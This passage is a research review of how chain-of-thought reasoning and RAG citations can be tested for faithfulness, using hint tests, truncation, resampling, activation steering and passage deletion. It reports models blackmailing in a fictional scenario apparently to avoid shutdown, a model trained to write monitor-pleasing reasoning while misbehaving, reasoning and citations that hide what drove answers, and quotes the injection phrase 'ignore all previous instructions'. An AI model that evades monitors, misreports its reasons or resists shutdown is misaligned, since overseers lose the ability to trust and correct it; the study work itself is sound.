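Suppose the assistant gives "paid twice" a probability of 0.30 when it is not shown the remark and its reasoning was written without it. Adding the remark but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.40, a direct effect of 0.10. Leaving out the remark but substituting the reasoning the assistant wrote after reading it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.70, an indirect effect of 0.40. The remark therefore changes the probability mainly through what the assistant writes about the ledger.

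Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models from the Llama and Gemma families on three sets of questions. By the usual scoring, at least 80% of the switched answers had unfaithful reasoning. But with the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for every model and set of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, which gives the model the answer.

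Zaman and Srivastava used a scoring model that was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the chains of thought it flagged actually mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of those that did. They therefore repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

The indirect effect also may not show that the cited considerations matter. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", the model could simply copy the letter. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence against this explanation in *Thought Branches*. They asked a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 each exam question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one chain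 of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by only the first sentence of that reasoning, then by the first two, and so on, and had it finish the response 100 times from each point.

The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues added sentences, rather than jumping at one sentence as it would if the model were only copying a stated conclusion. They call this "nudged reasoning" because the hint affects many small decisions about which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

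The considerations in such reasoning do affect the answer, but they mislead readers about why the model chose them over others. Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant based on CVs that differed only in the name. The reasoning in such tests almost never mentions ethnicity or gender, but the name changed which considerations the model wrote down, and those considerations affected its decision. Someone reading only one chain of thought would see plausible remarks about seniority and miss the influence of the name.

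Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions occur because no short text can list everything that affected an answer. To support this, they sampled reasoning repeatedly and measured how often at least one chain of thought mentioned the hint. With 16 samples, this figure reached almost 90% for one model given the professor hint. But repeated sampling raises the figure for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If a model mentions it 13% of the time on every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone who reads only one reply from that model would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

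Zaman and Srivastava reply that the figure does not measure repeated chances alone, because it barely rose for the metadata and black-square hints in the small models. But it would also barely rise if a model almost never mentioned a hint.

### Cutting, altering and replacing the reasoning

Hint tests can't reveal whether the reasons that a model did write made any difference. For that, an experimenter has to change the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways, mainly with an assistant of 175 billion weights:

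- *Truncation*: they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
- *Inserted mistakes*: they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.
- *Paraphrase*: they had another model reword the reasoning without seeing the question.
- *Filler*: they replaced the reasoning with a row of dots.

In one problem used by Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the whole population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The altered figure changed the answer even though the correct figure was still in the question.

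The effect varied greatly between sets of questions. The middle columns of this table show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all the points at which Lanham and colleagues intervened.

| Questions | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 44% | 52% | 28% → 43% |
| Logic problems | 26% | 31% | 42% → 43% |
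| Exams in many subjects | 12% | 21% | 68% → 71% |
| Easy school science | 2% | 7% | 96% → 96% |

Reasoning that changes an answer doesn't necessarily improve it. On the logic problems, it changed many answers but hardly affected accuracy. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-weight model more often than those of the 175-billion-weight model, which could probably answer more of the questions without written reasoning.

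Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, so the model was probably not relying on a hidden code in its wording. Filler text didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning probably came from its content and not just from the extra computation that more text allows. The filler result doesn't hold for every model. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models learned to use meaningless filler to solve problems they had previously failed.

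If an answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut short, that is only weak evidence that the stated reason is false. The assistant may have concluded "paid twice" from the ledger entries before it wrote about them. Its sentence about the entries would then give the right basis for the answer, even though the assistant didn't need to write it to reach that answer. A step's effect can also be hidden when a model reaches the same answer in two ways, for example by both recalling and calculating the square root of 144. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after a model has settled on its answer can still be faithful. They had no independent way to observe how the model reached its answers, so they could rule out particular failures but couldn't confirm that any chain of thought was faithful.

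### Removing one step at a time

Edited text may also affect a model differently from text it would have written itself. Macar and colleagues tested this in a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to protect themselves. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, into the models' reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains of thought had little effect on average, and the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Tests that insert mistakes, such as those by Lanham and colleagues, may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its own reasoning.

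*Resampling* avoids this problem. The experimenter keeps the reasoning before a chosen sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and compares the outcomes when the next sentence is similar to the original with the outcomes when it is different. The comparison needs enough continuations of both kinds. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which uses this method, warns that its estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original.

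A model may also drop an idea in one sentence and write it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning, then measured how much the outcome had changed. They tested four reasoning models, using 20 chains of thought from each that ended in blackmail. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and affected the outcome more.

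The sentence about survival looks like a false reason for the blackmail, but the experiment tested only the effect of writing that sentence. The threat of being shut down was in the context throughout, so it could have directly influenced the model's plan even when the sentence was removed. A further test would remove the threat from the scenario and see whether the blackmail stopped.

### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

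Hints and edited reasoning are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same failures occur without them. The researchers asked 15 assistants questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y south of X?" They used 4,834 pairs in which the correct answer to exactly one question was "yes", and collected ten replies to each question.

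Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina isn't, and answered "no" 198 times out of 200. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered "no" 126 times out of 200. In one of these replies, it argued that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any meaningful sense. Each argument looks passable on its own, but the model can't have been following both consistently.

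A single contradiction could be chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of the same kind, the model leaned toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
3. The question with the lower accuracy was the one where this leaning would produce the wrong answer.

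GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was second at 7.42%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small allowance for reasoning, had a rate of 0.04%, or two pairs. With a much larger allowance, its rate rose slightly, partly because it made up reasons for answers to questions it had previously declined to answer. When the researchers collected 100 replies per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still counted as unfaithful. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may differ for current models.

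The contradictions suggest that the form of the question affected the answer and that the reasoning omitted this influence. The model may still have based each answer on the facts it cited, because changing the order of two names might lead it to recall different facts and reason correctly from them. For example, models sometimes gave the same film different release dates in the two replies. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalization is more likely, because the changes systematically favour one answer and because activations partly encode this leaning before the reasoning begins, but they grant that they haven't settled the direction of causation. A low rate of contradictions is also limited reassurance, since a model could answer both questions consistently and still omit the influence of a user's remark from its reasoning.

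### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked for a model's answer in its activations before it had written any reasoning. They used five assistants from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The questions in each task had two possible answers. The four tasks were to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from some premises, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether an action is socially acceptable.

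The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the final colon. Using 500 questions for each task, they averaged the activations that preceded a "yes" answer and those that preceded a "no", then subtracted one average from the other:

*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no).

They then scored 500 new questions by how closely the activations pointed in the direction *w*. The accuracy figures below are the probability that a question the model later answered "yes" scored higher than one it later answered "no", so guessing would give 0.5. In a separate test, they took questions the model had originally answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer.

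| Task | Accuracy of the early reading | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The early reading was least accurate on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. It raised one model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

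To test whether the direction *w* also affects the answer, Cox and colleagues *steered* the models by adding a multiple of *w* to their activations. This flipped more than half of the answers that were originally correct. Adding a random direction of the same size also flipped many answers, but its effect levelled off at about 50%, as we would expect if the disturbance left the model guessing between two options. Steering along *w* always flipped more answers than a random direction did, most clearly in the larger models.

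In some steered replies, the answer didn't follow from the written reasoning. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged that same statement implausible. Other replies included invented facts that supported the new answer. Cox and colleagues take both patterns as signs that the model could still reason and was aiming at a particular answer. However, in a sample of 200 flipped replies, their classifier labelled 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like general damage to the model's reasoning.

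When there are only two possible answers, it is hard to tell whether changing a model's activations had the intended effect or just damaged the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which each change to the activations has a known target answer. For example, if an experimenter replaced the activations for "£400" in the assistant's reasoning with those for "£250", the total for two such payments should change from £800 to £500, which a damaged model would be unlikely to produce.

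An almost perfect early reading doesn't show that the answer is final. If the assistant's activations encode two payments against one invoice, a probe may be able to predict "paid twice" before the assistant has written anything. The assistant could still change its answer if it found a refund on page 30 while reasoning. In the anachronism results, the early reading was nearly perfect and replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed few answers, but substituting wrong reasoning changed most of them. Although the models could usually reach the answer without the reasoning, they often followed it when it supported a different answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* distinguishes whether a model *needs* its reasoning from whether the reasoning *constrains* what follows.

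Cox and colleagues added *w* at every word after the prompt, which also changed how the model processed its reasoning and produced its final answer. To show that the early activations determined the answer, they would have to change only the activations at the colon.

They also tried the method on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. They could still predict its answers on anachronisms with accuracy above 0.9, but steering flipped hardly any more answers than steering in a random direction did. They suggest that its answers depend more on the written reasoning, which its training rewarded for leading to correct answers.

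### Whether a chain of thought explains an answer

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation of the answer unless further tests support it. They require that the answer depend on the written steps and that the steps include every important cause. They also ask that the reasoning be sound, though less strictly, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain its errors. They expect failures to persist because a model computes along many routes at once, while a text can usually describe only one. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that 217, including 14 of the 35 on medicine, relied on the chain of thought as an account of what the model was doing.

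Part of the disagreement is about how complete an explanation must be. Zaman and Srivastava think a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning every influence, and Barez and colleagues agree that it needn't describe every internal computation. They differ over hints. If removing a professor's opinion from the prompt would change the answer, it seems reasonable to count that opinion as a cause important enough to include in even a short explanation. But hint tests classify the whole chain of thought as unfaithful when it omits the hint, which discards the evidence that its other steps may have contributed to the answer.

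The strongest evidence that written reasoning matters comes from tasks that a model can't do without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This fits the large effects on algebra in Lanham and colleagues' experiments. An assistant totaling forty pages of payments will probably need to write down running totals, and changing one of them should change the answer. But it may be able to spot two payments against one invoice without writing anything, in which case the sentence about them could have no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

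Barez and colleagues accept that models rely on written steps in some complex tasks, and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. If a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, that is good evidence that its stated reasons aren't false, but it doesn't show that the model stated all of its reasons. For example, the running totals could determine the assistant's answer, while the bookkeeper's remark, which the assistant didn't mention, determined which payments it included in them.

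*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor their models. Its experiments suggest that they might. METR proposes treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, rather than as a story about how it reached its answer. Training can make the scratchpad less useful for monitoring, though. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and the model learned to write such reasoning while still misbehaving.

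Monitoring many chains of thought can also reveal an influence that a single explanation omits. If an assistant mentions its users' suspicions in 13% of the replies that those suspicions influence, a firm that reviews thousands of chains of thought will soon notice the influence, but a user who reads only one probably won't.

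## Tests of whether cited passages were used

Because reading the two ledger entries can't show whether the assistant used them, an experimenter has to change the entries, or the text around them, and see what happens to the answer and the citation.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between citation correctness and faithfulness with a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document stating this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or learned it in training and then cited a document that matched it. The citation is correct either way, but it is faithful only if the document affected the answer.

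A citation can also be faithful without being correct. Suppose the ledger lists payments on 3 and 17 March against different invoices, and the assistant misreads them as payments against the same invoice. It cites the entries that led it to answer "paid twice", but they don't support that answer. Wallat and colleagues would not call this citation faithful, because their definition requires the document both to support the statement and to help cause it. Separating the two conditions is still useful, since somebody correcting the mistake needs to know which entries the assistant misread. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *contributive* sources, which cause a model to write a statement, from *corroborative* sources, which support it.

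*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, describes two failures. A model can cite a real authority and describe it accurately even though that authority had no effect on its verdict. It can also invent a citation even though its verdict follows the real authority.

Some researchers use "faithful" to mean what is called correct here. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), for example, counts a citation as faithful if the source supports the claim. A high score on this measure does not show whether the model used the source.

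### Checking that a quotation is real

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for exploring legal and other disputes, in which a language model uses a set of reference documents to answer questions. Before the user sees an answer, the server checks that every cited document is in the set and that every quotation appears in the passages the model was given. If the answer fails, the model gets one more attempt. If that fails too, the user sees only a short notice.

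This check catches invented documents and altered quotations. But a quotation passes whenever the passage exists and the server supplied it, even if the passage doesn't support the answer or had no effect on it. For example, one of the program's built-in cases is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a well-known dispute over who owned a baseball. A model might have learned about the ruling in training, answered from memory and then quoted the court accurately, and its answer would pass.

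### Citations in research reports

Research agents search the web, read what they find and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. They checked whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim it was cited for. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims.

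Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. That evaluation used different systems and a different test. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that automatic judges disagree so much that no single figure is trustworthy. Even a perfect judge of support would measure only whether citations are correct, not whether the model used the cited passages.

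*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether cited passages were used. It studies three open-source systems in which several agents search, take notes and pass them to an *orchestrator*, which assembles the report. On 20 research tasks, the best system's final citations supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation, compared with 28.5% for the second system and 7.1% for the third. To locate the errors, Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with the text it had received. One type of error is *uncited input reliance*, in which a sentence follows from the agent's input only if the uncited parts of that input are included.

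In one system, the agent that wrote the report sometimes cited the ID numbers of another agent's notes instead of web pages. Such citations are useless to most readers, but they may identify the writing agent's evidence more accurately than links to pages it never saw.

Hirsch and colleagues compare texts, so they can tell which inputs could have produced a sentence but not which ones did. If a cited page and an uncited note contain the same figure, the sentence passes their test even if the agent copied the figure from the note. As a remedy, they told the best system's orchestrator not to use information without citations, which raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 tasks, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. Comparing texts can't show whether the orchestrator stopped using uncited notes or became better at finding citations for them.

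When several pages support the same claim, a model also has to choose which to cite, and that choice can depend on layout. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved a GPT-5.4 agent's searches and selected 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They then had the model write its answer again, changing only the order of the two pages or the presentation of one of them. Rewriting a page with headings and lists instead of continuous prose increased its citations by an average of 0.50 per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). The wording also changed somewhat, so layout may not explain all of the increase. When they repeated 30 groups of these trials without further changes, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite the page at all changed. They measured only which page the model cited, and either page could have supplied the fact.

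### Removing or rewriting the cited passage

The simplest way to test whether an assistant used a cited passage is to delete the passage and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the assistant may have ignored the passage, or another passage may have been enough to support the answer, such as a bank statement showing the same payments as the deleted passage.

A stricter test keeps the passage and makes it contradict the answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this as follows:

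1. They gave a model a question and five retrieved passages, and found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the passages and the answer.
2. They replaced that value throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
3. They asked the question again with the altered passages.
4. If the model gave the false value, they counted the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeated the original value, they counted the claim as coming from memory. They discarded answers with neither value and most answers with both.

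The test used 800 questions for each of six models, and between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classified claims came from memory. The rate mostly rose with size among the five Qwen models, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. In the four models with at least 3 billion weights, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages, so citations gave readers almost no help in telling the two kinds of claim apart.

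A test that alters a value in the cited passages must change every copy of it, including any in the titles. In an earlier version of their experiment, Abbas and colleagues altered the passages but not their titles, and the measured rates of answering from memory were about twice as high. A model that took the original date from a title would have looked as if it were answering from memory.

The size of the change also matters. Qwen2.5-7B repeated its original answer 4.6% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the real one, 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years away, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Presumably the model is more likely to reject an absurd date. But it may still have used the passage when the date was correct, so repeating the original answer shows only that the model could answer from memory, not that it did so the first time.

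Abbas and colleagues also tested whether automatic checks of support could identify claims made from memory, and found that they did no better than chance. They explain this by arguing that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument is sound for ordinary passages, since a correct but unfaithful citation will pass any check of support. But it doesn't explain their result, because they had removed the original value from the passages. The cited passage could no longer support a claim from memory, and a good checker should have detected this. The result is also evidence that the checkers missed a changed date.

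### Planting words in an irrelevant passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether matching words can attract a citation to a document that doesn't support the claim. They used Command R+, a model of 104 billion weights that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer from retrieved documents. Its standard prompt has it write an answer without citations and then a version with them. Wallat and colleagues

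1. collected its cited answers to real search questions;
2. took a cited phrase, usually two to four words or parts of words, such as "Emperor penguin";
3. appended the phrase to a document that the model had not cited for it; and
4. ran the model again and checked whether it now cited that document for the phrase.

Wallat and colleagues counted only the 63 to 70% of cases in which the new answer contained the old phrase. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. They called these citations *post-rationalized*. They acknowledge that the test assumes the added words don't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that they tested only one model.

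Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a control that measured how often the model cited the same document without the added words. For relevant documents that the model had not originally cited, this almost never happened, because removing the words restores the original context, and with randomness turned off the model writes the original answer again. For documents already cited elsewhere in the answer, counting any citation of the document, the rate was 79 to 90% with the added words and 100% without them, so the high rate does not show that the added words caused the citations.

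Planting four words in relevant, uncited documents moved the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably better, and one was slightly worse on the web pages. The experiment could probably have detected a difference of about 7 percentage points, but it gave the agents fixed documents instead of letting them search.

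In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but the test doesn't quite show this. The article about Ledger may have produced the answer both times, in which case the original citation was faithful and only the new one was wrong. The rate measures how often a few matching words can redirect a citation, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. It is still a good reason to distrust citations as evidence that a passage was used. Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more charitable reading, that the model cites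 the altered passage because it now contains the words and the prompt requires answers from the passages.

### Comparing answers with and without documents

An experimenter can also ask the question without any documents. If the assistant can't say how many times the firm paid the bill until it has the ledger, the ledger must have contributed something. If it answers "paid twice" without the ledger, it didn't need the ledger but may still have used it when it was available. The test is therefore most informative about private or invented facts that the model can't have learned in training.

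Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of scoring whether a claim came from memory. They measured accuracy as Cox and colleagues did, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The best methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages, and scored 0.79 on average. Methods that compared whole sentences scored 0.67 to 0.70, and methods that removed individual passages scored 0.59 to 0.67.

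They found that the useful part of the comparison was the model's probability before it saw the passages. The method detects what the model already knew, which is only a rough guide to what it used. It also isn't accurate enough to flag individual citations, because most claims come from the passages. In an invented example, 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector flags 70% of those and 25% of the rest. It flags 56 claims correctly and 230 wrongly.

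### ContextCite and redundant passages

*ContextCite* takes the idea of removal further by removing many parts of the context at once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Divide the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Choose random subsets of the sentences, keeping each sentence with probability one half.
3. For each subset, compute the probability that the model would give its original response, and convert it to *log-odds*, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).
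4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences remain.

The formula is

log-odds of the response ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* remains and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score, an estimate of how much it raises the log-odds. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero. This *sparsity* makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the number of subsets the method needs. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

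Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with tasks that included answering questions and summarizing news. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the response fell. ContextCite matched or outperformed methods based on the model's attention, similarity of meaning, and removing one sentence at a time.

Removing several passages at once also helps when each of them would be enough to support the answer, because removing one at a time can fail to show that the model used any of them. For example, if a bank statement and a ledger both show two payments, an experimenter can measure the log-odds of "paid twice" with both documents present, with each one alone, and with neither.

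| Passages in the context | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds predicted by the additive formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.0 | 98% | 5.4 |
| Ledger only | 3.8 | 98% | 2.4 |
| Bank statement only | 3.8 | 98% | 2.4 |
| Neither | −2.0 | 12% | −0.6 |

When both passages are present, removing either one lowers the log-odds from 4.0 to 3.8, so each scores 0.2 and neither seems to matter. Fitting the additive formula to all four cases without a penalty gives each passage a weight of 3.0, the average of the 0.2 it adds when the other is present and the 5.8 it adds when the other is absent.

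The score of 3.0 shows that the passages matter, but not that either would have been enough. Two passages could also score 3.0 if the log-odds were −2.0 with neither, 1.0 with one and 4.0 with both, in which case the assistant would need both to reach 98%. The formula fits this second case exactly but is off by 1.4 in every row of the first, so an experimenter can tell the two apart by checking the fit. Even the full table doesn't show whether the assistant used both passages when it had them, or used one and would have turned to the other only if the first were missing.

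Random removal can also fail to detect reliance on a fact that many passages repeat. If ten web pages contain the same figure and each page is kept or removed whole with equal probability, a random subset lacks all ten only once in 1,024 draws on average. With 32 subsets, the chance that at least one lacks all ten pages is about 3%. Every page could then score near zero, even though the answer depends entirely on the ten together.

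Abbas and colleagues list several later methods, including ways to remove one passage at a time with less computation and training that rewards a model for citing passages that are necessary and sufficient for its statement. Most still rely on deletion. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead replaces activations inside the model to find the components that affect whether it writes a citation. It argues that behaviour alone can't reveal faithfulness, because a model can write identical text whether it used a document or its memory. That is true of a single reply, but comparing a model's replies before and after a document is altered does provide evidence. Finding the components that produce citations also doesn't show what produced the answer, which would require tracing the passage's effect on the claim itself.

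### When a document conflicts with what the model knows

Most of these tests create a conflict between a document and what the model learned in training, and models handle such conflicts differently. In about a quarter of the cases Abbas and colleagues recorded for their largest Qwen model, the answer included the false value from the passages, the value learned in training and an objection that the source seemed wrong. The 7-billion-weight version produced one such answer. These answers use both the document and the model's training, so they don't fit a test that attributes each claim to only one of them.

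Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, studied how a model's confidence responds to evidence. In *Bayesian* epistemology, a person's degree of belief is a probability. Evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H* if P(*H* | *E*) is greater than P(*H*), disconfirms it if P(*H* | *E*) is lower, and is irrelevant if the two are equal. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence and asked for an answer and a level of confidence. These are the average results for science questions:

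| Evidence supplied | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| True | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Conflicting with the truth | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Right answer reached by luck | 83.5% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |

True evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence more than conflicting evidence did, though it should have made no difference. On a set of arithmetic problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74.0% to 93.1%, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

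These averages are hard to read as changes in one degree of belief, because each is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. A model that abandons a true answer for the false one in a document may be just as confident as before, so its average confidence would stay the same even though its confidence in the original answer had fallen sharply. Measuring P(*H* | *E*) properly would require fixing the answer in advance and asking the model for its probability each time. The two models are also well out of date.

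The last row of the table is the most relevant to citations. In these cases, the supplied text contained the right answer but supported it only with a guess or a vague memory. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73% to 88%, nearly as much as with true evidence, although its stated confidence fell slightly. The text clearly affected GPT-4o's answers, but since it gave little reason to believe the right answer, it probably had this effect just by stating it.

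### When a passage matters for the wrong reason

If removing a passage changes the answer, the passage influenced the answer, but perhaps not through the evidence in it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to look for *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control a model's response. ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. An injection such as "ignore all previous instructions" can determine an answer without offering any reason to believe it. A passage can also affect the answer through its length or position. Such deviant causal chains are a problem for causal theories of basing.

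Rewriting the passage rules out many of these explanations, since its length and position stay nearly the same. But if the rewrite changes a date from 1975 to 1985 and the model's answer changes with it, the model may simply be copying whichever date appears near a name. It might copy the date even from a sentence that calls that date a common mistake.

To test whether the ledger's content matters as evidence, the experimenter could leave both payments in place and add "reversed" beside the second. As a control, she could add "cleared" instead. An assistant that treats the entries as evidence should answer "paid once" when the second payment is marked "reversed" and "paid twice" when it is marked "cleared". If it answers "paid twice" both times and cites the same two entries, it may have used the ledger only to notice that the invoice number appears twice.

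## Whether models can report what moved them

Most users won't delete ledger entries and rerun the conversation. The bookkeeper is more likely to ask, "What made you think we paid twice?" The assistant's reply helps her only if it depends on whatever produced its original answer.

### Information a model contains, uses and can report

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes three ways information can be present in a system. A system *contains* information if someone could in principle recover it by examining the system's internal states. It *uses* information if that information shapes which conclusions it reaches, or which it keeps when challenged. Information is *available* to the system's self-assessment if it shapes the system's judgements about whether its conclusions are justified.

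We tend to assume that people can draw on whatever guides their conclusions when they assess those conclusions. Agolli thinks this assumption is too hasty for language models. A probe might find that the assistant's activations encode a refund on page 30 of the ledger, even though the refund affects neither its answer nor its explanation. Or the bookkeeper's remark might produce the answer "paid twice", while the assistant mentions only the ledger when she asks why. In the second case, the assistant used the remark, but the remark was not available when it explained itself. (Agolli is mainly concerned with whether a model can tell that a conclusion is justified, but the distinction applies equally to whether it can tell which reason it answered for.)

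### The attribute a model names and the one that predicts its choices

To check a model's account of its reasons, researchers need an independent estimate of those reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) derived one from the model's other choices. They gave the model pairs of invented options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other in at least one respect. The model had to choose the drug that would most improve a five-year patient outcome, then name the attribute that mattered most, replying, for example, "A. Safety." Other problems with the same structure concerned policies and software.

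For each model and subject, they fitted a formula to the choices on 400 problems:

logit Pr(choose A) = β₀ + Σ*f* β*f* · *d**f*.

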